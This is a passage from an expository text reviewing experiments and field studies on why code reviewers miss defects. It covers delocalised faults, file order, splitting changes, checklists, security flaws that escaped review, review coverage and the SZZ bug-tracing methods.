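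This time 69 students inspected about 200 lines of an airline booking program, with 23 students assigned to each method. The code had 14 defects, eight of them delocalised. The percentages below come from the detection rates in Dunsmore's thesis.

| Reading method | Delocalised defects found | Other defects found | All defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 45% | 62% | 52% |
| Systematic | 46% | 42% | 44% |
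| Use cases | 38% | 46% | 41% |

The 23 systematic readers found delocalised defects 84 times in total, and the 23 checklist readers found them 82 times. This barely supports Dunsmore's conclusion that systematic readers were more effective at finding such defects. The systematic readers did much worse on the other defects, so their method closed the gap between the two kinds mainly by making the easier kind harder to find.

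The checklist's lead is also uncertain. The overall difference between the three methods was significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the usual 5 per cent. The researchers had also derived the checklist from earlier experiments, and 11 of the 14 defects resembled ones from those experiments. For example, one planted defect was an unused parameter. The checklist had a question about unused parameters, and 83 per cent of its readers found the defect, compared with about a quarter of the other readers. A company whose programmers keep making the same mistakes might see a similar benefit, but a checklist is less likely to help with a mistake that nobody has made before.

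In both experiments, systematic reading seemed to help weaker students and hold back stronger ones. Cooper (2010), in *Empirical Investigations Supporting an Extensible, Theoretical Approach to Understanding Software Inspections*, complains more generally that researchers design reading strategies as if all inspectors were alike. He also points out that we don't know how far an inspector should pursue one concern before the risk of neglecting others outweighs the benefit. The table above shows this trade-off.

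Use-case reading did worst overall, and students complained that it was slow, but it may be the best method for faults like the shop's. Systematic readers follow references out of the code in front of them, and `can_save` contains no reference that leads to `average_price`. The only connection is that `can_save` decides which orders exist and `average_price` has to process them. A scenario in which a customer saves an empty order and the nightly report then runs would take a reader through both functions. The results give slight support for this. Thirty per cent of use-case readers and 26 per cent of checklist readers found one delocalised defect, a missing method call, but none of the systematic readers did. A missing call is hard to notice when summarising existing code, as systematic readers do.

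### Two ends of the same change

All these students read complete classes, but Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli gave their participants diffs in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019). Fifty developers, 46 of them professionals, each reviewed three changes in a web browser, with a display like an ordinary review tool's. The changes came from jEdit, a text editor that none of them had worked on. Reviewers saw 31 lines of new code with three defects in the small change, and 233 and 490 lines with ten and nine defects in the two large ones. The researchers had planted most of the defects, and they classed six of the 22 as delocalised.

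The delocalised defect in the small change was a pair of swapped arguments (the values in a call). The change let users rearrange the columns in a list of files. It added a method to one file and a call to that method in another:

```
void columnMoved(int from, int to)                // first file
columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex())     // second file
```

If a user drags a column from position 2 to position 5, the call passes 5 first and 2 second. But the method takes the first number as the starting point, so it tries to move column 5 to position 2. The computer can't object, because both values are whole numbers and either order is legal. To be sure of the mistake, a reviewer has to read the order in the method, remember it while moving on to the call, and compare the two. (An alert reviewer might find "to, from" suspicious on its own, but the call would be correct if the method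 listed its values that way round.)

One of the large changes contained two more defects of this type, so detection in the small and large changes can be compared fairly directly. Of the 25 developers who reviewed that large change before the other one, 19 had found the swap in the small change, but only nine found the first swap in the large change and eight found the second. Results were similar among the 25 developers who reviewed it last, of whom 19 found the swap in the small change, ten found the first swap in the large one, and eight found the second.

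This is good evidence that people are more likely to miss the same kind of mistake in a larger change, but it doesn't establish why. The developers may have missed more because they had more code to keep in mind, or because they spent less time on each line. On average, they spent eight and a half minutes on the 31 lines of the small change, or under four lines a minute. They went through the large change with the swaps at about 20 lines a minute, eight times Fagan's planning figure for inspections. Much of that change was code that had only moved, so some skimming was reasonable. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the developers were overloaded or had put in less effort than the task needed.

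The developers lost patience, and their mean review time fell from 30 minutes for the first large change to 21 for the second, even though the researchers had varied which of the two came first. The average number of defects found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. The number of delocalised defects found stayed at about 0.7 per review, but there were so few to find that the researchers could easily have missed a real fall.

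The developers always reviewed the small change first, so tiredness might have affected the comparison between small and large changes. It probably doesn't explain much of the difference, since they found the swaps about as often in their second large review as in their first.

### Working memory

Remembering the order of two values while looking for a call relies on working memory, which holds information briefly while a person uses it. Baum and colleagues therefore gave 45 of the developers a standard test of working memory, in which they solved simple sums while remembering letters shown between the sums. The developers scored one point for each letter they recalled correctly, up to 50.

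The researchers used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, to compare developers' memory scores with the number of defects they found. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It was 0.24 for delocalised defects and −0.01 for other defects. If there were no ties, 0.24 would mean that in about 62 out of 100 pairs of developers, the one with the better memory also found more delocalised defects, compared with 50 if there were no relationship.

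The correlation is weak, but it appears where one would expect. Developers who found many delocalised defects tended to have high memory scores, but plenty of others with high scores found few. The number of delocalised defects found correlated more strongly with time spent reviewing, at 0.44, and slightly more strongly with how often a developer normally reviewed code, at 0.31. None of these figures shows cause and effect, since a conscientious developer may both take longer and find more. Still, they are no reason to choose reviewers by memory test, and Baum and colleagues took them as a sign that good reviewers largely acquire their skill rather than being born with it.

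If people missed more defects in the large change because it overloaded their memory, its size should have affected those with low memory scores most. The researchers looked for this effect and found no significant evidence of it.

They also tested whether it helps to show related parts of a change close together. The typical developer found more defects per hour with a good order than with a deliberately bad one, but the difference was well short of statistical significance. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants and ended up with 50, so the experiment doesn't settle whether order matters. (Whether a file's position in the list affects how much attention it gets is a separate question.)

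Another 37 people gave up during the large reviews. They had less practice at reviewing and had done worse on the small change, so the detection rates for those who finished are probably higher than for developers in general. But real reviewers usually know the program and can ask the author questions. They also see far fewer defects per line, and one participant said they rarely saw code that bad.

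### Where the missing information was

In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, the developers could expand the display to show the whole of a changed method, but they could not open the rest of the program. They didn't need to, because the change contained everything necessary to find each defect. The experiment therefore measures how well people connect two parts of a change, not how well they connect a change with unchanged code.

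When developers could see all the relevant code, delocalised defects were not much harder to find than the others. Based on the averages that Baum and colleagues report, the developers found 35 per cent of the delocalised defects and 40 per cent of the rest. In the library experiment, where the missing information lay outside the 200 lines, the figures were 51 and 76 per cent. These results fit the idea that the main difficulty is going to look for information, and that combining it is relatively easy. But one experiment used students and the other mostly professionals, and the defects were different. One experiment also had only six delocalised defects and the other nine, which is very few to generalise from.

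The library experiment used complete classes, but the 200 lines were new code for an existing program, much like a diff that only adds code. Some of the information the students needed was in older parts of the program, but some was in Java's own library or in the documentation. Dunsmore and colleagues never varied the location of this information while keeping the defect the same, so we can't say how much of the difficulty came from the location and how much from the defects themselves.

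Both groups of researchers also put every mistake in the code that people were reading. `purge` makes a bad comparison, and the call to `columnMoved` passes its arguments in the wrong order. A reader may need other code to recognise these mistakes, but the line to correct is in the code they were given. In the shop's program, the changed line does exactly what the shop asked for, and the crash happens in a function that nobody is reading. These experiments didn't measure how often people find a fault like that. The evidence on such faults comes from failures in real projects.

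The swapped arguments would make a good test of the simpler case. The researchers could put `columnMoved` in the old version of the program, so that the diff contained only the call, and let reviewers open any file. Some would look up the method, and others would assume that the call was right. When a 31-line diff contained both the method and the call, 38 of the 50 developers found the defect, and probably no more would find it if the diff left out the method.

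## File position and the limits of reviewer attention

Reviewers pay more attention to the first files in a diff than to the last. In one experiment, moving a file from first place to last cut the share of people who found a defect in it from 61 to 36 per cent. A better file order, smaller changes or a checklist might spread attention more evenly, but most of these remedies don't get reviewers to look at code that did not change.

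### Fewer comments further down

GitHub and most other review tools list changed files alphabetically, so when a reviewer gets to a file depends largely on its name. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of this order in 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Only 26,685 of these had any comments from human reviewers. Among those with two to ten files, the first files received the most comments, with fewer towards the end of the list. The rank correlation between a file's position and its number of comments was −0.20, which is weak but very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large.

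Some of this pattern has explanations other than limited attention. Test files tend to come late in the alphabet, and reviewers comment on them less. Fregnan and colleagues controlled for this, as well as for the number of changed lines and the number of people commenting, and later files still received fewer comments. A reviewer may also notice a repeated mistake in the first file and ask the author to correct it everywhere, which leaves later files without comments however carefully the reviewer read them. The researchers found such comments in eight of the 100 pull requests they checked, so this practice probably accounts for little of the pattern.

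*Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) found a weaker correlation, −0.12, in 9,475 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a commercial program for writing code. Neither study can rule out that files early in the alphabet give reviewers more to comment on. Separating the effect of a file's position from the effect of its contents requires showing reviewers the same file in different positions.

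### The same defect in first and last place

Fregnan and colleagues ran an experiment with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Each reviewed a change of five short Java files without knowing that the first and last each contained a defect. For 50 of the participants, the researchers swapped the two defective files by renaming files. The other 56 saw them in the original order.

One defect was an unhandled corner case. The documentation of a method said that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10 per cent discount, but the code left out level 2:

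```
if (membershipLevel > 2 && membershipLevel < 5) {
    discountRate = 0.1;
}
```

The other was a missing `break` in a list of shipping costs by country. In Java, `break` stops the program from running on into the next case. Without it, a British customer paid the British rate and then had the result doubled:

```
case "UK":
    shippingCost = shippingCost * 1.27;
default:
    shippingCost = shippingCost * 2;
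```

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The researchers describe the result for the corner case as 64 per cent lower odds. Odds are the chance of finding a defect divided by the chance of missing it, so they were 34 to 22 (1.55) when the file came first and 18 to 32 (0.56) when it came last. The chance of finding a defect falls by a smaller percentage than the odds. A 50 per cent chance means odds of 1, and cutting those to 0.36 leaves a chance of 0.36 ÷ 1.36, or about 26 per cent. A 90 per cent chance would fall to about 76 per cent.

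Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) write in *Breaking the Alphabet* that developers were 64 per cent less likely to detect defects in the last file. Detection actually fell from 61 to 36 per cent, a relative drop of about 41 per cent, and only for one of the two defects.

For the missing `break`, the difference was not statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this defect takes less effort to find. Every other country in the list has a `break`, so a reviewer can spot the gap without understanding shipping. One participant who found it habitually checked for missing `break` statements after leaving them out of their own code. The corner case looks fine on its own, so a reviewer has to read the documentation, keep it in working memory and work out which levels the condition covers.

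This is plausible, and if it is right, position most hurts the detection of defects that a reader can find only by comparing the code with something else. But the experiment doesn't establish that position affects the two defects differently. Detection of the missing `break` also fell, by nine percentage points, and with 106 participants that drop is compatible with no effect or with one as large as the effect on the corner case.

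The first file was visible on participants' screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet when the researchers revealed the defects and asked whether position had affected their chances of finding them, 73 per cent said no for the corner case and 76 per cent for the missing `break`. Fregnan and colleagues take this as a sign that developers are unaware of the bias, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If nobody does better when the file comes last, a fall of 25 percentage points in detection means that position decided the outcome for about one participant in four, and the other three would have been right to say no.

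Most developers who have thought about the order in which they review files dislike it. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 1,355 developers and found that 42 per cent go through files alphabetically, while only 10 per cent consider that order optimal. The survey also reports that 63.9 per cent were concerned that file order might make them miss bugs, but that figure includes both "yes" and "maybe" answers, and only about 8 per cent said yes.

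It is less clear what order would be better. Bagirov and colleagues put the files with the most changed lines first, but this was only slightly better than alphabetical order at bringing the files that reviewers had commented on to the top. The test was biased against the new order, since the reviewers had written those comments while looking at an alphabetical list. In a more direct test, reported in *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers wrote 23 per cent more comments when a tool reordered the files. They were also somewhat better at picking out the files that needed attention. Still, some file has to come last, so reordering helps only if the tool can tell which files matter least.

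### Comments and later bug fixes

If reviewers neglect the last files in a pull request, more bugs should remain in those files. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for this pattern in 330,343 pull requests, each with at least two files, from 182 projects.

They first confirmed that reviewers spread their comments thinly over large changes. With each extra file in a pull request, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7 per cent, so ten extra files lower the odds by about 60 per cent. A file with a 50 per cent chance of a comment in a two-file change would have about a 29 per cent chance in a 12-file change. Some of this may be harmless, because large changes often include many trivial edits that need little comment, such as renaming a method that dozens of files use.

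The researchers then counted a file as having a latent bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix in that file. They recognised bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" or "crash" in the programmer's description. By this measure, the rate of latent bugs rose from 56.7 per cent for files in first position to 61.5 per cent for files in 30th.

Taken literally, these figures would mean that reviewers missed a bug in more than half of all files. A baseline that high suggests that the measure is loose. It includes only files that somebody changed again, which leaves out those that worked and needed no further changes. The next fix might also concern a bug that was years old or elsewhere in the file. Rahman and colleagues checked a sample of 384 descriptions by hand and found that their keywords identified bug fixes well. But this confirms only that the later change was a fix,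 not that the earlier reviewer could have seen the bug. The researchers themselves call the label a proxy rather than ground truth.

With interaction faults, the measure can count a bug against the wrong review. Suppose the shop repairs its nightly report by making `average_price` handle an empty list. Because the fix is in the report's file, the measure would count a latent bug against whatever pull request last changed that file, perhaps a harmless edit from two years ago. It would count a bug against the review of `can_save` only if the next change to that function's file also happened to be a bug fix.

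The rise of under five percentage points is therefore weak evidence about position. Only very large pull requests have a 30th file, so the comparison also mixes position with size. Across all files, the correlation between position and latent bugs was 0.02, close to zero. A measure this loose could hide a real effect, so the low correlation doesn't prove that position is harmless.

Size made a bigger difference. The rate was above 60 per cent for pull requests with two or three files, fell to 35.1 per cent for those with ten, and was back above 59 per cent for those with more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones give them too much to read. Another possibility is that many small pull requests are bug fixes to troublesome files that soon need another fix. Rahman and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations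 with their data, and they don't recommend aiming for ten files.

Files with comments were no safer than files without. After adjusting for the size of the pull request, files with a latent bug had 17 per cent higher odds of having received a comment than other files. Rahman and colleagues call this an "attention-effectiveness gap". One reason for it is that reviewers often comment on things other than defects, as most comments at Microsoft did. Another is that reviewers comment most on code that looks difficult, which tends to have more bugs. If a reviewer catches two of the four bugs in a complicated file, that file still has more bugs than a simple file with one bug and no comments. A long discussion is therefore not proof that a file is sound, but the study gives no reason to think that comments are useless.

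### Splitting a change in two

Developers can avoid long lists of files by making smaller changes. They often put unrelated work into one pull request, such as a new feature and a cleanup of old code. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested whether separating the two helps.

The 28 participants were professional developers and graduate students. They first practised by adding three features to a small Java version of Pac-Man. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes in seven files. The changes gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour and moved some shared code. Half of the participants received the changes as one pull request and half as two. The researchers had planted three defects in the changes.

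| | One mixed change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of a possible 42) | 20 | 17 |
| False reports of defects | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Splitting the change did not help reviewers find more defects. They found slightly fewer, but that difference could easily be chance, as could the difference in suggested improvements. Only the fall in false reports was statistically significant, and it rests on seven reports in total. The researchers also ran many tests without correcting for their number, so the result needs repeating. Even the mixed change was short enough to review in a quarter of an hour, so splitting might help more with changes long enough to tire reviewers.

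Screen recordings showed that reviewers of the separate changes more often opened other files to see what the changed code called or what referred to it. They had looked at such context before finding 13 of their 17 defects, compared with 12 of 20 for reviewers of the mixed change. Di Biase and colleagues think this is why reviewers of the separate changes made fewer false reports. One reviewer of the mixed change, for example, wrongly complained that only one class used a certain method. Looking at the related classes would have shown that several of them used it too.

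Splitting a change can also go wrong, as it did for the team at Google whose smaller changes came to depend on each other. The participants in this experiment received two changes that each made sense separately. If the shop had allowed empty orders in one pull request and adapted the nightly report in another, the reviewer of the first would have been less likely to notice the connection than if both changes had been in the same pull request.

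### Checklists for changes

A checklist can direct reviewers' attention to a kind of mistake wherever it occurs in the list of files. Students with a checklist did best in one experiment by Dunsmore and colleagues, but results for modern code review have been less encouraging.

For *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (2022), Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues hired 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India and analysed the results of 67. They reused the three jEdit changes from Baum and colleagues' experiment. One group of developers worked unaided, and a second had a checklist of 18 questions, with at least one relevant to each defect. The third had a guided version of the checklist, which took them through each changed class and method and showed the questions that applied to it.

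On average, the unaided developers found 7.0 per cent of the defects, those with the checklist 9.7 per cent, and those with the guided checklist 7.3 per cent. The differences were not significant overall. The guided checklist also took about half an hour longer. Most of the developers had little or no reviewing experience, and many could not answer basic questions about what the changes did. Because every group found so few defects, the experiment provides little evidence about how checklists would work for experienced reviewers. The results suggest that a relevant checklist question is of limited use to someone who doesn't understand the code.

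In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues found that a simple instruction had a much larger effect. They gave 150 participants a change with two security flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated method of encryption. Participants asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the flaws as those given no special instructions. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when it was tailored to the change and its flaws. Many reviewers evidently could recognise such flaws but weren't looking for them. The instruction also told them what kind of problem mattered, which a reviewer in ordinary work may not know.

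### Code that is not on the list

In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, the last file in a change was on screen for about 70 per cent as long as the first. But a file that did not change gets no time unless the reviewer decides to open it. When the shop's programmer edits `can_save`, the list of changed files contains one file, and `average_price` is not in it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, developers' most common complaint about large reviews was that it is hard to understand a change's overall impact, especially when important context lies outside the modified files.

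Reordering can't solve this, because it only rearranges files already on the list. Many developers in the survey wanted tools to group files that depend on each other. A tool that tracked those dependencies could also display unchanged files that rely on the change, but adding them to the diff would give the reviewer more to read.

Splitting a change might help indirectly, since reviewers of the separate changes explored more of the program. But di Biase and colleagues put all three defects inside the changes, so their experiment can't show whether this exploration finds faults in unchanged code. The reviewers also explored by following calls and references, and no call or reference connects `can_save` with `average_price`.

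Of the three remedies, only a checklist can directly prompt reviewers to consider unchanged code. The guided checklist didn't, because it covered only classes and methods in the change. Fagan's 1976 checklist did better, since it included questions about calls from one module to another. For `can_save`, a useful question would be "What relies on the condition that this change removes?" Judging by the security experiment, the question alone might lead some reviewers to look where they otherwise wouldn't, though none of these studies tested that. A reviewer would still have to know about the nightly report or find it to answer the question.

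## Defects that passed review in open-source projects

*RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 11,910 pull requests in Firefox introduced a new bug despite review and automatic tests. That is 12.2 per cent of all changes, and the true share must be higher because some bugs have not yet been found or linked to a pull request.

Project records show which faults got past reviewers, including ones that no experimenter would have thought to plant. In one large project, reviewers missed security flaws more often when a change spanned several directories and when spotting the flaw required knowledge of code elsewhere. It is much harder to learn from records why reviewers missed a fault, or whether more thorough review would have helped.

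### Comparing catches with misses

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) is a case-control study of Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. The method comes from medicine, where researchers look back for differences between people who have a disease and similar people who don't. Paul and colleagues compared reviews in which the reviewer caught a security flaw with reviews in which the reviewer approved a change that contained one.

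Researchers started with 404,878 code reviews from 2011 to 2019. To find reviews that caught flaws, they searched reviewers' comments for 105 keywords such as "overflow", "deadlock" and "unsafe". They narrowed the 7,572 matching comments by hand to 516 reviews where a reviewer had pointed out a real flaw and the programmer had acknowledged or fixed it. To find reviews that missed flaws, they traced 239 security flaws that developers had fixed later back to the changes that had contributed to them, which gave 374 reviews.

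The number of caught and missed flaws in the sample depends on how the researchers searched, so the share caught (516 of 890, or 58 per cent) isn't a detection rate. The sample can still be used to compare different kinds of change. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 flaws in bug fixes and 50 of 100 in other changes. The odds of a catch are 80 to 20 (4) for bug fixes and 50 to 50 (1) for the rest, a ratio of 4. If the researchers find every miss but only a tenth of the catches, they will have 8 catches and 20 misses for bug fixes, and 5 catches and 50 misses for other changes. The apparent detection rates, 29 and 9 per cent, are far too low, but the odds are 0.4 and 0.1, and their ratio is still 4. This works only if the search finds the same share of catches in both kinds of change.

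Paul and colleagues collected 18 attributes of each review, such as the number of files and the reviewer's experience. They dropped six that overlapped heavily with others and used the remaining 12 in a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a catch vary with each attribute when the others stay the same. Nine of the 12 made a significant difference. Given one catch and one miss at random, the model would give the catch the higher probability about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This figure comes from the reviews used to build the model, so the model would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

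### Scattered changes, busy reviewers and bug fixes

The number of directories in a change was the strongest predictor of whether reviewers caught a flaw. Each additional directory was associated with about 24 per cent lower odds that they would catch it. At that rate, a flaw with a 50 per cent chance of being caught in a one-directory change would have about a 30 per cent chance in a four-directory change.

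However, the number of directories was so closely correlated with the number of files and changed lines that Paul and colleagues kept only directories in the model. We therefore can't tell whether reviewers miss flaws because a change touches distant parts of the program or because there is more to read. Paul and colleagues suspect that many scattered changes mix unrelated work, and they recommend avoiding this. However, splitting a change didn't help reviewers find more defects in di Biase and colleagues' experiment.

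More surprisingly, reviewers with many past reviews were more likely to miss flaws. The odds ratio for catching a flaw was 0.99 per past review, which is a small effect, but some reviewers had done hundreds. If the effect were constant, a hundred more past reviews would cut a 50 per cent chance of catching a flaw to about 27 per cent.

Paul and colleagues offer three possible explanations. People who review a lot may grow tired and careless, or they may have less time for each review, or finding security flaws may take skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. Another possibility is that experienced reviewers get the hardest changes, just as a hospital's best surgeon may lose more patients because she treats the sickest ones. The model adjusted for code complexity and the number of directories, but neither measures how subtle a flaw was.

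Paul and colleagues advise managers not to overburden reviewers, which makes sense if experienced reviewers miss more because they are tired. But if they miss more because their work is harder, passing that work to novices could let more defects through.

Experience with the particular file did seem to help. Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect when they had taken part in a larger share of the file's earlier reviews (odds ratio 1.83). This fits the finding at Microsoft that reviewers write more useful comments on code they have seen before.

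Reviewers were also more likely to catch flaws in changes marked as bug fixes, with an odds ratio of 4.55. If they caught half the flaws in other changes, they would have caught 82 per cent of those in bug fixes. Paul and colleagues think reviewers are more cautious with bug fixes, and suggest labelling other risky changes to encourage the same caution. Reviewers may also have a better idea of what to look for in a bug fix because somebody has just diagnosed a problem in that code, and labelling a change "security critical" would not give them that knowledge.

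Reviewers also caught more flaws in longer reviews, and Paul and colleagues advise against rushing. But catching a flaw itself makes a review longer, because the programmer has to fix the code and the reviewer has to check it again. We can't tell from the data how much each effect contributes to the association.

### The types of flaw that escaped

Reviewers caught nearly all the flaws of some types and almost none of others. The table shows some of the largest groups.

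| Type of flaw | Caught | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 | 0% |
| Improper release of a resource | 71 | 4 | 5% |
| Poor coordination of code running at the same time | 182 | 23 | 11% |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 | 21% |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 | 88% |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 | 89% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 95% |

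Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch flaws they can see in a few lines and to miss those they could find only by running the program or understanding more of it. A function that opens a file and never closes it may look wrong on its own. Using memory after it has been freed is harder to spot, because one function may free the memory while another, perhaps in an unchanged file, keeps using it. Each function can look correct by itself, like `can_save` and `average_price` in the shop's program.

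The need for context doesn't fully explain which defects reviewers miss. To find a race condition, where the result depends on which of two operations happens first, a reviewer has to consider what other code is doing at the same time. Yet Chromium OS reviewers caught most of these flaws, and Paul and colleagues infer that the developers were experts in this kind of programming. Reviewers may handle scattered information well enough when they know the kind of problem and expect it.

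The keyword search also contributed to the extreme percentages. The list included "race", "deadlock" and `strcpy`, the name of a dangerous function, but not "input" or "validate". The search would have missed a comment such as "validate this input first" unless it also contained a listed keyword. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some flaws that reviewers caught, but argue that this doesn't affect their results. That is true only if the search missed the same share of these catches for every type of flaw, which seems unlikely.

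Other research supports the finding about unchecked input. According to a summary in *SeRe* (2026), Yu and colleagues found that reviewers often flagged race conditions and unreleased resources but often missed cross-site scripting and SQL injection, two attacks that exploit unchecked input. In an online experiment reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), developers found such flaws much more easily when the code made a possible attack visible. Without a familiar attack scenario, many missed the flaw even after the researchers told them the code had a vulnerability. The experiment is better evidence of a cause than the Chromium OS records, because the researchers controlled what the developers saw.

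### Review coverage and participation

Researchers can also use project records to test whether less-reviewed parts of a program have more bugs after release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) did this in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* for two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and one release each of VTK and ITK, which process images. They treated each directory as a component and counted the bugs developers fixed in each one during the six months after release.

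Review coverage was the share of a component's changes that had gone through review. Participation had three measures: the share of changes approved only by their author, the share approved faster than 200 lines an hour, and the share approved without comment from a colleague. The models adjusted for other factors associated with bugs, such as a component's size, its earlier bugs and the number of people working on it.

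McIntosh and colleagues estimated that components had up to two additional bugs with low review coverage and up to five with low review participation. Both figures describe extreme cases in Qt 5.0.0. The two bugs are for components where less than 6 per cent of changes had gone through review, and the five are for components where authors had approved at least 84 per cent of changes themselves. The researchers made these predictions for a hypothetical component with typical values for everything else. They rounded the predicted number of bugs up to the next whole number, so "five" means more than four, and a prediction of "one" could be close to zero.

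The evidence on coverage is mixed. It improved the model significantly in only two of the four releases, Qt 5.0.0 and VTK. The totals that McIntosh and colleagues report also allow a simple comparison without any model:

| Release | Fully reviewed components with bugs | Other components with bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
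| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

In Qt 5.1.0, fully reviewed components were much less likely to have bugs than the rest, but review coverage made no significant difference once the model accounted for other factors. In Qt 5.0.0, the difference before adjustment was small, but coverage did matter in the model. In ITK, fully reviewed components had bugs more often than the rest. If review strongly reduced bugs across projects, the results should be more consistent.

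Nine Qt components for communicating through serial ports had many bugs, and no more than 10 per cent of their changes had been reviewed. Much of this code came from an incubation area with lax rules, before Qt adopted its review tool. The lack of review may have let bugs through, but experimental code might have had many bugs anyway.

To study participation in reviews, McIntosh and colleagues looked only at fully reviewed components, which left too few in VTK to analyse. Components with more undiscussed changes had more bugs in all three remaining releases, while self-approval and hasty reviews each made a significant difference in only one.

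### What survives the reanalysis

*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the Qt data with methods from a later version of McIntosh and colleagues' study, and added six releases of the Chrome browser. Its models explained the number of bugs almost equally well with or without the review measures.

The importance of each measure also varied between releases and projects. Hasty review was one of the strongest predictors in Qt 5.1, but McIntosh and colleagues had left it out of their model for Qt 5.0 because it overlapped with other measures. The length of discussions mattered in Qt but not in Chrome. When measures rise and fall together, small choices about which to keep can decide which one seems important. Krutauz and colleagues discussed their results with McIntosh, who said he didn't believe review measures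 could dominate traditional ones such as size.

The researchers then built a Bayesian network, a diagram that links two measures only if they are still related after accounting for the others. In the combined data, only three measures were directly linked to bugs after release: a component's earlier bugs, its size, and the number of people who had each made less than 5 per cent of its changes. Review measures were linked to bugs after release only indirectly.

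This doesn't show that review has no effect. About 90 per cent of Qt 5.0.0 components were fully reviewed, so coverage couldn't explain much of the difference between components even if review prevented many bugs. Earlier bugs may also result partly from poor reviews, so a model that adjusts for them may remove some of review's effect.

The estimates of two and five additional bugs are too fragile to use as predictions, and full coverage clearly doesn't guarantee sound code. The association between undiscussed changes and bugs is best supported in Qt, where Krutauz and colleagues also found a direct link when they analysed the releases together. But they used the number of undiscussed changes rather than the share, and a busy component tends to have more undiscussed changes and more bugs. The link was absent in Chrome.

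To infer causes from associations, researchers have to assume which things affect which. *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (2026), which is about automatic tests, explicitly assumes that reviewers' experience affects both how thorough a review is and how likely bugs are. If so, anyone who compares thorough reviews with cursory ones has to account for who did the reviewing, or they may attribute the effects of experience to thoroughness. The difficulty of a change causes the same problem, and project records don't measure difficulty well. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning changes to reviewers at random.

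Associations are still useful for deciding where to look. If reviewers often miss flaws in scattered changes, a company can give those changes an extra check without knowing the cause. But it can't assume that splitting the changes or replacing the reviewers would help.

### Finding the change to blame

To identify the reviews that missed a flaw, Paul and colleagues used a version of SZZ, a method named after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. The original method takes the lines that a bug fix removed or modified and attributes the bug to the earlier change that last touched them. This assumes that "a bug-inducing change adds lines that are later removed by a fix" (*Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, 2023).

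That assumption often fails. Risse and Böhme (2026) explain in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* that the method has nothing to trace when a fix only adds lines, such as a missing input check. They tested it on Linux kernel fixes for which developers had named the changes that introduced the bug. On average, only 49 per cent of the changes that the original method identified were actually at fault, and it found 60 per cent of all the changes at fault. Risse and Böhme's AI agent raised these figures to 78 and 76 per cent.

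Interaction faults are especially hard to trace because developers often fix them in a different place from where they were introduced. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in more than 13 per cent of Linux cases, the fix and the change that caused the fault had no file in common. For example, a programmer may rename a function but forget to update a call to it in another file, which somebody later corrects.

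If the shop repaired its nightly report by adding a check for empty lists to `average_price`, the original SZZ method would have no line to trace. The version that Paul and colleagues used would attribute the defect to whoever last changed the lines just before and after the check, but the review that mattered was the one of `can_save`. Paul and colleagues inspected the results by hand and may have corrected mistakes like this, but only if they thought to look at `can_save`.

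McIntosh and colleagues counted the bugs in each component instead of tracing them. Much like Rahman and colleagues' measure of latent bugs, this assigns a bug to the place where it was fixed. Both methods are therefore likely to misplace some of the faults that are hardest to see when reading only the changes.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger test to collect 265 real changes with security flaws for evaluating AI reviewers. For most of the changes, they ran the same attack on the program before the change, after it, and after the repair, and required the attack to succeed only after the change and before the repair. A similar test would point to the `can_save` change, since an order with no items would cause a crash only after it, but someone would first have to suspect the change and know which input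 to try.

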